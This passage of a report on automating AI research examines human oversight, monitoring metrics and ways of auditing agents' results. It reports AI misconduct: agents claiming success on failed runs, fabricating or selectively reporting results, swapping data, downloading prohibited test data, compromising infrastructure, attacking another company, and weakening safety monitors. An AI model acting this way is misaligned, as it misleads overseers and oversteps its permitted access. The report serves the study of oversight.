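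But these gains depended on the evaluator. When the agents optimized one benchmark instead of several, the result didn't generalize. The weak-to-strong agents had optimized a single chat task, and their methods transferred less reliably. However, the two studies' tasks and models differed too much to show that the number of benchmarks was the reason. Anthropic's researchers had to choose and check every benchmark before the August search could start, and the hourly cost doesn't include that work.

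The approach is therefore practical for problems that several independent tests already measure well. A newly discovered failure may have no benchmark at all, leaving agents nothing to optimize. Chen and colleagues also expect slower progress on failures that appear only after a model has worked for days, because each measurement would take far longer than the half-hour of training that let their agents try hundreds of ideas.

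## Human direction before and during the runs

An evaluator can score only what people have decided to measure, so people first contribute to a campaign before any run begins. They can step in later by approving a plan, checking a configuration, watching a run start or ending a line of work. But their time is limited, and at the largest laboratories agents now work many more hours than people do.

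### Where a person can step in

The times in this table are rough estimates for a project whose runs take a few hours each.

| Decision | What the person has to see | Time needed | Waste it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | earlier work, available data, a possible measure of success | hours to days per project | a whole campaign on a question that is trivial or impossible to test |
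| Approving the plan | baseline, data, number of runs and seeds, expected GPU-hours | 30–60 minutes per plan | experiments that can't answer the question or don't fit the budget |
| Reading the configuration | the settings that the program actually used, next to the plan | about 10 minutes per type of run | invalid runs |
| Watching the first minutes | error log, loss, memory use | 5–15 minutes per new program | early crashes that leave GPUs reserved for hours |
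| Stopping or redirecting | raw results, GPU-hours used so far, the agent's next step | 10–30 minutes per decision | more runs on a dead end |

The choice of question affects every later run. In the CodeScientist experiments, having people select the ideas seemed to raise the share that led to discoveries. Reading the configuration helps only if the person can see what the code did. In Li's campaign, a list of the requested settings would have looked correct throughout, even though the code ignored two of them.

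A check is worth the time if

q × L > t × w

where q is the chance that the check saves a run, L is the cost of the run, t is the time the check takes and w is the hourly cost of the person. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $25. A five-hour run on eight GPUs costs about $140 at $3.49 per GPU-hour, so the check pays for itself if it saves at least 18% of such runs. A five-minute run on one GPU costs about $0.29, and no human check of a single run that small could be worthwhile. But if 1,000 small runs share the same code, they cost about $290 together, and one check of that code pays off if it has a 9% chance of finding a fault that ruins them all. It therefore makes sense to check each change to shared code instead of each run. The formula also understates the benefit, because it leaves out the harm that a wrong result does once later experiments build on it.

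A system that waits for approval can waste computing time. If a plan is ready at 8 p.m. and nobody reads it until 8 a.m., eight reserved GPUs waste 96 GPU-hours, worth about $335. Agon once lost a night of computing time waiting for a decision it didn't need. A queue of experiments that people have already approved would avoid most of this waste.

### Four research attempts

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, set out to produce research papers with as little human help as possible. Six agents, all using Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed ideas, wrote hypotheses and plans, judged the results and outlined the paper. Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. The ideas came from combining pairs of published papers. Before choosing the final four ideas, Trehan and Chopra asked the researchers who wrote those papers whether the ideas were good and feasible.

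| Idea | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Help agents cooperate with partners they haven't trained with | failed while the agent was implementing it |
| Plan ahead using a learned model of an unpredictable environment | failed when the results were evaluated |
| Train a model of an environment with a different loss | failed when the results were evaluated |
| Detect attempts to get around a chatbot's safety training from how much its answers vary | led to a published paper |

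The published paper reported that the detection method can fail on models with stronger safety training. It appeared at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required each paper's first author to be an AI system and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

The system had a revision agent to decide what to do after a failed experiment, but it rarely ran because people ended most failed experiments themselves. The other agents were poor at recognizing when to stop. In one case, they kept testing a hypothesis even though the baseline performed 95% below its known level. Suppose a baseline that should score 100 scores 5, and the new method scores 10. The new method doubles the baseline's score, but the comparison doesn't show how it would do against a working baseline. The agents should have repaired the baseline first. A fixed rule could catch this without a person, for example by blocking further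 tests until the baseline comes within 5% of its published score.

Other mistakes were visible in the plans. The experiment with the new loss used the baseline Dreamer, which learns by interacting with its environment, but the plan assumed a fixed set of recorded data. The plan for the unpredictable environment allowed six hours on one GPU, which was far too little. Experts had raised concerns about the computing requirements, but the agents never addressed them. The run hit its limits with 1% of the training steps complete. Claude Code treated this as an error to fix and replaced the planned method with a simpler standard one. An expert reading the two plans would probably have caught both problems before the runs started.

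People also need access to the raw results. The agent that judged the experiments tended to rely on the coding agent's summaries, which often reported success despite clear failures. Even in the project that succeeded, a batch of unusable output went unflagged until a person looked at it.

Trehan and Chopra nevertheless estimate that AI did at least 95% of the experimental design, execution and writing for the published paper. This figure measures the amount of work, and a few short human decisions can matter more than their share of it suggests. If humans had not ended failing experiments, the system might have spent much more on the other three ideas. Nobody continued those experiments, so it is unknown how many would have recovered. Four ideas are also too few to estimate a failure rate, and all the language models date from 2025.

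### OpenAI's September report

OpenAI's figures come from far more people and newer models. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

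By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday in OpenAI's research organization. Until June, their total runtime had been below total human working time. As Jungco points out, 3.1 eight-hour workdays are 24.8 agent-hours, spread over several agents running at once. The count includes agents started by other agents and weights all runtime equally, so an agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much as one that spends a day solving a problem.

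Researchers also ran more experiments. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August, the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The increase went along with greater use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, but OpenAI's available compute had also grown significantly. The two causes are hard to separate because

experiments per researcher = GPU-hours per researcher / GPU-hours per experiment

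If a researcher has 10,000 GPU-hours a month and each experiment uses 100, they can run at most 100 experiments a month. Doubling the GPU-hours raises that limit to 200, even without agents. Agents could also raise the count without speeding up research, by splitting one large experiment into several small ones. Comparing researchers with equal compute but different access to agents would give better evidence of whether agents speed up research.

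OpenAI used another AI agent to classify whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any point on its graph with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 50%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. This probably affects open-ended research most, because its outcome is often unclear for months.

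Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over the last six months of the data, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one intervention, so a person usually had to be available while an agent worked on a task of this length. This figure doesn't measure how much help the agents needed, because an intervention can be a one-line clarification or a complete change of approach.

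The work researchers delegate has also changed. In January, it was mostly writing code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and the monitoring of runs had grown noticeably, while high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the tokens agents produced. This fits OpenAI's account that people set the direction, although tokens are an imperfect measure because deciding what to study takes far fewer of them than writing a program. Researchers also asked each other for less technical support. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them.

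### OpenAI's November report

On 18 November, OpenAI published a stricter measure, the share of tasks that agents complete without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Estimated human time | Unaided success in March | Unaided success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

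Some of the remaining 54% of the shorter tasks succeeded with help. OpenAI also updated its method after September, so the November figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

Some of the improvement may come from people learning what to delegate, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose agents complete 70% of one kind of task and 10% of another. If 20% of the tasks researchers assign are of the first kind and the rest are of the second, the overall success rate is 22%. If the first kind's share rises to 60%, the success rate rises to 46%, although the agents are no better at either kind. Conversely, if researchers gave their agents harder tasks in October than in March, the figures understate how much the agents improved.

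Between 1 August and 18 October, agents completed 79% of their training-run monitoring tasks without help, but only 25% of their tasks writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. The monitoring result is good news for automated research, because watching the first minutes of a run takes human time and is easy to neglect. However, the 79% is a share of tasks, so it doesn't show what share of faults the agents noticed.

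Use of agents had grown quickly since the September report. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, and more than two-thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

| OpenAI's researchers | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per researcher per day | 3.1 | 5.7 |
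| Daily agent use, median researcher | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily agent use, 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $23,000 |

The dollar figures are list prices, and OpenAI's costs may be much lower. At METR's rate, an eight-hour day of a researcher's time costs $1,200, so the median researcher's agents would cost twice as much as the researcher if OpenAI paid list prices. The higher figures don't necessarily mean more work because, as EconoTimes notes, researchers may have switched to more expensive models, or the models may have started to use more tokens.

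Researchers value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep access to frontier agents. In interviews, however, researchers criticized the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped to produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage in ideas, The Rundown AI reports. People's lead in choosing what to study may therefore be shrinking, though the evidence for this is a handful of interviews.

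### Where halted compute goes

People at OpenAI also stopped work on a much larger scale during the summer. Fortune (2026) reports that the company paused some training after its agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments and later restored it with more restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Until 6 August, most of the reinforcement-learning compute still assigned to Astra-class models went to testing the new safety and security measures.

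On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so OpenAI allowed the model to run only in more secure environments. In the following week, the GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the decline. If A is the number of GPUs that Astra had before and O is the number that the others had, then

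0.172 × O ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so O is about 2.9 times A. Out of every 100 GPUs in these workloads, Astra's share fell from about 25 to 10, while the others' rose from about 75 to 87. Total use dropped by only about 2%.

OpenAI thinks researchers moved some of their work to other models, and staff accounts support this. The evidence covers only reinforcement learning during one week at one company, and there is no way to know how much work on the other models would have grown anyway. But the result is plausible, because GPUs are expensive and researchers usually have more ideas than they can test. Restricting one model therefore slows work on that model much more than it slows research as a whole. OpenAI argues that people discussing the pace of AI should also consider where the restricted compute goes.

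Within a single campaign, a person who stops a 40-GPU-hour run after 10 GPU-hours frees the remaining 30. If the next job in the queue has the same fault, it will waste those hours too, so someone also has to correct or clear the queue.

### When agents outnumber people

The amount of human review per hour of agent work falls quickly as the number of agents grows:

review per agent-hour = daily review time / daily agent-hours

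A researcher might spend two hours a day reviewing agents' work, the most that Safdar and Saadeldin spent on their single agent. That would allow 4.8 minutes to review each agent-hour if the agents did 3.1 workdays of work per day, and 2.6 minutes if they did 5.7. If a team gave up 40% of its members to keep its agents, as in OpenAI's survey question, each remaining person would have two-thirds more agent work to review.

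Interruptions also increase with the number of agents. If four agents each need help once an hour, their supervisor gets a request every 15 minutes on average. Few people outside the laboratories supervise several agents at once yet. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that just over 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents simultaneously at some point in a week. OpenAI's own staff use agents far more heavily. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the top 1% of its daily users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June. In October, the average for researchers was already about 46 hours.

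Agents can save human attention by asking for approval only before important steps. Anthropic describes a case where Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use, which left the engineer with one decision to make. This works well only if the agent describes the problem and its tests accurately, but the agents in Trehan and Chopra's project often reported success when their experiments had failed.

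Laboratories also use automated monitors and send only the most worrying cases to people. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing regular figures on such oversight. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports the first of these figures. In August, a real-time monitor covered more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's agents and blocked more than 21,000 of them, about one in 47,000. A second monitor, which reads completed work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer.

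It would be impractical for people to review every flagged transcript, since 100,000 transcripts at 20 minutes each would keep more than 800 people busy full-time. The quality of the oversight therefore depends largely on how well the software ranks the cases. If 1,000 of the flagged transcripts were serious, people would review only 5% of them even with a perfect ranking, and the software would have to handle the rest.

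These monitors may also do little to improve experiments. The real-time monitor checks for dangerous actions, and comparing a new method with a broken baseline isn't dangerous. Monitors also need protection. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards designed to flag problematic AI behaviour.

### Measuring oversight

None of these figures shows whether people are keeping up. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics for tracking automated AI research, many of them about oversight. They define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing what agents produce. The main quantity of interest is

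oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Oversight capacity depends on expertise, working time and tools. A company can have plenty of capacity and still achieve little oversight if it decides that reviews are too slow or expensive.

Automation can narrow or widen the gap. Agents take over routine work, which gives researchers more time for review, and they leave detailed logs that make their work easier to inspect than a person's. But they also produce more code and experiments to check. Researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to notice errors. If companies employ fewer researchers, fewer people are available to check the work.

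Six of the proposed metrics bear directly on human control:

| Metric | What it records | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI in high-stakes decisions | how far AI influences research priorities, large training runs and releases | relies on what staff report |
| Researchers' time | hours that people spend on each activity, including oversight | tracking software raises privacy concerns |
| Permission lists | what agents may do with and without human approval | teams have to keep the lists current |
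| Oversight retrospectives | share of agents' outputs with defects, for each level of review | every output needs a record of who reviewed it |
| Subversion incidents | attempts by agents to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | hard to define and detect |
| Red-team experiments | share of deliberate sabotage attempts that the company's checks catch | tests differ from real work |

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start with the first three, which are the easiest to collect. The time records are hard to interpret without the others, because if researchers spend twice as many hours on review, oversight may have improved or the agents may be making twice as many mistakes.

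The retrospectives take the most effort but come closest to measuring the gap. For automated research, they could record how many results turn out to be invalid after a full review, a brief check or no review. These comparisons can mislead if people review mainly the riskiest experiments. Suppose 5% of unreviewed results are invalid, compared with 3% of reviewed ones. Review would seem to prevent 40% of the errors, but if 10% of the reviewed results would have been invalid without review, it actually prevents 70%. Choosing some experiments for review at random would give a fairer comparison.

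Companies may not want to publish all of this, since details of their checks could help someone get around them and details of their research could help competitors. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for some of the metrics, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. This was not a controlled experiment, so separating causes is difficult, as it is with OpenAI's count of experiments. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but the public did not see most of the evidence METR had found most informative,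 because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other AI developers.

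## Checking results after the runs

Reviewing finished work is the last chance to catch an invalid result before later experiments build on it. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, call automated research auditable only if

effort to verify ≪ effort to generate

where ≪ means "much less than". Reviewers should be able to check a claim using the report, its sources and a record that links the two. If they have to rerun experiments or piece together the system's reasoning from its logs, the research fails this test.

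### What an artifact trace needs

Ordinary logs are often not enough to check a result. In one project, the original AI Scientist tried to reduce the computation needed for training without losing accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but used 23% more computation, and the paper still claimed better efficiency. The logs showed what had run, but not why the system counted the result as a success, so independent evaluators spent hours going through the code to find out. A link from the claim to the planned measure, the amount of computation used, would have exposed the contradiction quickly.

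| Part of the trace | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Plan saved before the run | whether the question or the measure of success changed later |
| Code version and the settings the program used | whether the experiment matches its description |
| Data lists and random seeds | leakage, missing data, whether a rerun gives the same result |
| Logs and raw outputs | whether the reported numbers exist |
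| All runs, including failed and rejected ones | whether the system picked the result for its test score |
| Link from each claim to a run and a measure | whether the number belongs to the claim |

Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures of auditability: the share of claims that a reviewer can trace to evidence, the share of citations that support their claims, the share of conflicts in the evidence that the report discloses, and the minutes an expert needs to check each claim. At five minutes per claim, a paper with 40 claims takes more than three hours to check.

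Most developers of automated research systems don't release enough for others to reproduce a run and check its results. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems and found that developers had released the code for 83% of them, but the necessary seeds or execution traces for only 38%.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested what a reviewer misses without the trace. They gave two systems, Agent Laboratory and the later AI Scientist, an invented classification puzzle that neither could have seen in training. In one experiment they reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, which limited any valid method to an expected score of 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller or artificial dataset, and its papers did not always mention this.

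In another experiment, each system chose among five finished projects. When the project with the worst training and validation results had the best test score, the AI Scientist picked it in 49% of trials. It never picked the project with the worst results when the test scores agreed with the other results. Readers can't detect this selection from a paper that presents only the chosen project.

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to detect such flaws. Its accuracy was 51% when given only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% when given the logs and code. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still need the logs to see which projects the system had rejected.

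### How FARS produced 166 papers

FARS (Fully Automated Research System), from the company Analemma, saved its traces on a large scale. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, describe four stages:

1. Ideation: starting from nine topics, agents read papers and write proposals, each with a single hypothesis. One agent looks for weaknesses in the ideas, and another accepts, returns or rejects each proposal. After repeated failures the system takes the best available draft, so a weak proposal can still get through.
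2. Planning: an agent turns the proposal into a list of experiments with detailed steps. The list covers the software environment, the baselines, the main experiments, an effectiveness check and follow-up analyses. A program checks that the plan is complete and in the right order, which doesn't show whether the experiments are any good.
3. Experiment: an agent works through the list one item at a time. Before each item, a second agent compares the detailed plan with the proposal. Afterwards the first agent assesses its own work, and a program checks that all the outputs exist.
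4. Writing: one agent links each claim to its evidence, and another writes the paper. The system then compares the numbers in the paper with the saved results.

FARS begins follow-up analyses only if the main experiments pass the effectiveness check. Otherwise it can write up a negative result. If, for example, follow-ups took half of a project's compute and 60% of hypotheses failed the check, skipping the follow-ups for those hypotheses would save 30% of the total compute.

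FARS's public campaign ran for 417 hours on a cluster of 160 GPUs. It produced 166 papers, used 21.6 billion tokens and cost about $186,000, including GPUs. On average, each paper cost about $1,120 and used around 130 million tokens and at most about 400 GPU-hours.

### What 282 reviews found

Analemma recruited volunteers to review the papers and gave them the code, logs and raw outputs. Fifty-five people wrote 282 valid reviews of 140 papers. They used the rating scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Scores run from 0 to 10 in steps of two, and 6 is the acceptance threshold. They were instructed not to mark papers down for being short or for reporting a well-tested negative result.

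The mean rating was 3.17, and no review gave more than a 6. Reviewers rated presentation higher than soundness or contribution. They criticized the experiments in 93% of reviews, including all 50 that gave a 6. The most common criticisms were that the experiments used too few datasets or didn't show that the findings would hold elsewhere.

Reviewers also reported integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers (28%). Tang and colleagues used a language model to sort the written comments. These were the most serious or common problems:

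| Problem | Reviews that mention it | Of these, reviews with a formal integrity flag |
|---|---|---|
| Biased or unsuitable experimental design | 64 | 22 |
| Contradictory numbers or statements | 37 | 19 |
| Invented methods, or methods that don't match the code | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated or untraceable results | 21 | 16 |
| Nonexistent or misused references | 16 | 13 |

FARS had already compared the numbers in each paper with its saved results, but that check evidently missed some errors. Nobody knows how many problems the reviewers missed, so the reviews can't support Tang and colleagues' conclusion that the human audit reliably caught the most serious problems.

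### The cost of an acceptable paper

Sixteen papers had an average rating of 6, which gives

$186,000 / 16 ≈ $11,600 per paper at the threshold

This figure is uncertain because it includes the cost of 26 papers that nobody reviewed. If those had passed at the same rate as the others, there would be about three more acceptable papers, and the cost per acceptable paper would be about $9,800.

The number of reviewers matters much more. Of the 45 papers with one reviewer, 14 (31%) reached the threshold, compared with two of the 95 papers (2%) with two or three reviewers. No rating was above 6, so a paper needed a 6 from every reviewer, which gets harder with each extra reviewer. If all 166 papers had passed at the 2% rate, each acceptable paper would have cost about $53,000. That figure is probably too pessimistic, since one strict reviewer was enough to fail a paper, but it shows how much the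 estimated cost per acceptable paper depends on the last stage of the calculation.

The reviews weren't fully independent. Reviewers chose their own papers, and two of FARS's developers are listed as reviewers. Where a paper had several reviews, the highest and lowest ratings were two points apart on average, which is about normal for such conferences.

The $186,000 does not cover the reviewers' time. If a careful review takes three hours at METR's rate of $150 an hour, two reviews would cost $900, nearly as much as producing the paper. Human review of this kind would then not meet Rasheed and colleagues' condition.

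### Checks that a program can do

Checking that the evidence exists takes less work than any other automated check. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) gave an agent eight short tasks, such as training an image model, and told it to criticize its own work. The agent claimed success on all eight, but none of the tasks had a finished run on record with the required files.

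EviBound adds two gates. Before a run, the approval gate checks a contract that names the run, the measures with their allowed ranges, and the files the run must produce. Three agents must approve the contract, and the gate rejects placeholders such as "TBD". After the run, the verification gate queries MLflow, a widely used program for recording experiments, to check that the run exists, has finished and has produced the files. The gate also checks any measures the contract requires. An agent gets up to two attempts to fix a failure at each gate.

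With both gates, seven tasks passed verification, and the approval gate blocked the eighth. The work took 26 minutes instead of 24, a small increase of about 8%. But the comparison exaggerates the gates' benefit. The unchecked agent didn't have to record its runs in MLflow, so missing evidence doesn't prove that it did no work. Chen also ran each task only once, with a model from 2024.

With only the verification gate, Chen counts two of the eight tasks as false claims, but also reports that this gate blocked both claims after the runs. The case for adding the approval gate is therefore weaker than the count suggests. The approval gate mainly saved computing time, which would matter more for runs that last days.

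A paper can also use a real result to support the wrong claim. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) analyses papers by nine research agents and finds that most unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong experiment, measure or run. For example, a log might contain a validation accuracy of 84% and a test accuracy of 79%, while the paper reports 84% as the test accuracy. A program that only searches the files for "84" would miss the error.

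The paper's checker tries to trace each number to the result it is supposed to describe. The claims it certified were nearly always correct, but most of the claims it couldn't certify could also be traced to a result. A failed check is therefore a reason to look further, and doesn't show that the claim is false.

Two other systems also examine the code. *VeriLoop* (2026) links reported numbers to the raw logs and has a second model look for errors such as a wrong statistical formula. The system in *Beyond the Text* (2026) reads and runs the code to test whether it does what the accompanying paper describes. This check could catch the invented or mismatched methods that reviewers found in FARS's papers.

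### DiscoveryAgent's audit agents

An audit agent is a separate agent that can search the whole trace, answer questions about it and repeat analyses. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (*DiscoveryAgent*, 2026) built such agents for a research system that saves every query, result and code version as a checkpoint.

To test them, the researchers took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent project on classifying stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. They scored the auditor with

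F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of flagged claims that really were false, and recall is the share of false claims that the auditor flagged. With the trace, the best auditor reached an F1 of 0.965. With only the report, it reached 0.268. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the trace the auditor must have missed most of the errors.

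The organization of the trace also mattered. Auditors did worse on the records of two other systems, where the evidence was harder to find. One altered report gave the share of stars with a certain measurement as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the main summary gave only a reference to the file containing the correct figure.

These scores would be lower in normal use, where far fewer than half of all claims are false. If an auditor flags 97% of false claims and 3% of true ones, 97% of its flags are correct when half the claims are false. When only 5% are false, 1,000 claims produce about 49 correct flags and 28 false alarms, so about 63% of flags are correct. The test also used errors that contradicted the trace, but in Li's campaign a faulty evaluation produced the wrong scores, so the report and the trace would have agreed.

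Queen and colleagues also tested whether audit agents help people. Eight reviewers had an hour each to find errors that the researchers had inserted into a paper. Four had only the paper and code, and the other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent.

| Average per reviewer | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

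The difference is large, but with four people per group, one very good reviewer could change the averages considerably. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the agent from that of the checkpoints. Of the 33 findings reported with an audit agent, 19 didn't match an inserted error. Some of these may be false alarms and others real errors that nobody had inserted. In one session, the audit agent withdrew a false accusation after the reviewer pointed to a figure in the paper.

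An audit agent also found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the hidden test data during a project on predicting the effects of protein mutations, although its instructions prohibited this. The audit agent traced the download to a particular round. The researchers went back to the checkpoint from the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses and continued from there. Without checkpoints, they might have had to repeat the whole project.

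### Automated reviewers give high scores

A language model that reads only the paper is cheaper than an audit agent, but it tends to be too generous. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) and *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) both compared AI and human ratings of ICLR papers. Tang and colleagues made a similar comparison for FARS.

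| Papers | Average human rating | Average AI rating |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR, Baumann and colleagues | 4.3 | 7.3 (GPT), 6.1 (Claude) |
| ICLR, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* | 4.3 | 6.8 (GPT), 7.9 (Llama), 7.9 (Qwen) |
| FARS, Tang and colleagues | 3.2 | 5.0 |

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) also reports that reviews written entirely by language models gave higher scores to papers of every quality. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites a benchmark in which most of the twelve models were more generous than people.

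AI reviewers rank papers differently from human reviewers, so subtracting a fixed number of points to correct for generosity would not make their ratings match. In Baumann and colleagues' test of 60 papers, the correlation between AI and human ratings was only 0.15, which means that one explains about 2% of the variation in the other. The AI reviewers' ratings correlated much more strongly with each other (0.49), so a second AI reviewer adds less independent information than it seems to. When a language model rewrote the papers without adding any experiments, their AI ratings rose by 0.45 points.

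Some evidence also favours AI reviewers. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three language models gave higher ratings to accepted ICLR papers than to rejected ones, although they used a narrower part of the scale. At AAAI 2026, another large AI conference, survey participants preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. But they thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain errors and exaggerate minor issues. AI reviewers can therefore provide useful comments even if their scores are unreliable.

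AI reviewers are least useful against fabrication. An audit cited in *VeriLoop* found that 21.2% of the claims in AI-generated papers were fabricated, and that AI reviewers missed 86.2% of the fabricated claims.

### Why agents in teams check less

Adding more agents doesn't ensure that one of them checks the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it couldn't do both.

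With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did, by 59 percentage points. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the model's teams did only 3 points worse on safety. The gap between teams and single agents was not consistently smaller for more capable models.

Agents in teams concentrated on their own parts of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix a problem when they found one. On the sepsis task, teams scored 24 points below single agents on average across the five models tested. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether an agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points. This suggests the lack of checking explains most of the gap, though the link was weaker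 on the news task.

Ordinary review by dedicated reviewers, fellow programmers or the manager didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Group chat helped only some models. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, let it edit any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents.

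The study covered software and consulting tasks, and all the models came from Anthropic. But research teams divide work in a similar way. One agent may prepare the data, another train the model and a third evaluate it. Each part can look correct even when the same images are in both the training and test data. It would therefore make sense to make one agent responsible for ensuring that the whole experiment is valid, including a complete test on real data.

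### Can an automated audit replace expert reading?

Each kind of checker finds different errors:

| Checker | Errors it can find | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check that evidence exists, as in EviBound | missing files, unfinished runs | a real number from the wrong run |
| Tracing of numbers, as in *Beyond fabrication* | wrong run, measure or experiment | a correct copy of an invalid result |
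| Comparison of paper and code, as in *Beyond the Text* | a method that differs from its description | a correctly coded but unsuitable experiment |
| Audit agent with the full trace | false claims, leakage, hidden selection | steps missing from the trace |
| AI reviewer with only the paper | unclear arguments, some technical errors | fabrication, undisclosed changes to the data |
| Expert with the full trace | a trivial question, weak baselines, too little evidence | details that take too long to look up |

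The case for replacing experts rests mainly on volume. FARS finished a paper every two and a half hours, and people can't trace every number at that pace. A few errors are enough to spoil a paper. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), one of the company's researchers points out that a single false claim can invalidate an entire output. If each of 50 claims has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are is

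0.99^50 ≈ 61%

Experts also disagree with each other. In Queen and colleagues' experiment, the four reviewers without an audit agent found only one inserted error in total. Software with a good trace already seems better at this kind of detailed checking than an expert who has an hour to do it.

The main argument against auditing traces is that many papers fail for reasons a trace doesn't show. The most common criticism of FARS's papers was that the experiments were too narrow to support their claims. Likewise, authors who reviewed the shadow evaluations objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning. Only six of CodeScientist's 19 candidate discoveries passed both outside review and an internal check of the code. An auditor may also miss the same errors as the researcher agent, especially if both use the same model.

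Automated audits can therefore do much of the tracing, but the evidence doesn't support relying on them to determine whether an experiment answers its question. Using them only for tracing would still save a lot of time. Two three-hour reviews of each of FARS's 166 papers would take about 1,000 hours. If an audit did the tracing and cut each review to one hour, the total would be about 330 hours.

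Experts would also need to check a random sample of the claims that passed the audit, because otherwise the errors it missed would stay hidden. If they checked 30 claims thoroughly and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the passed claims were wrong. To lower that limit to 1%, they would have to check about 300 and again find no errors.
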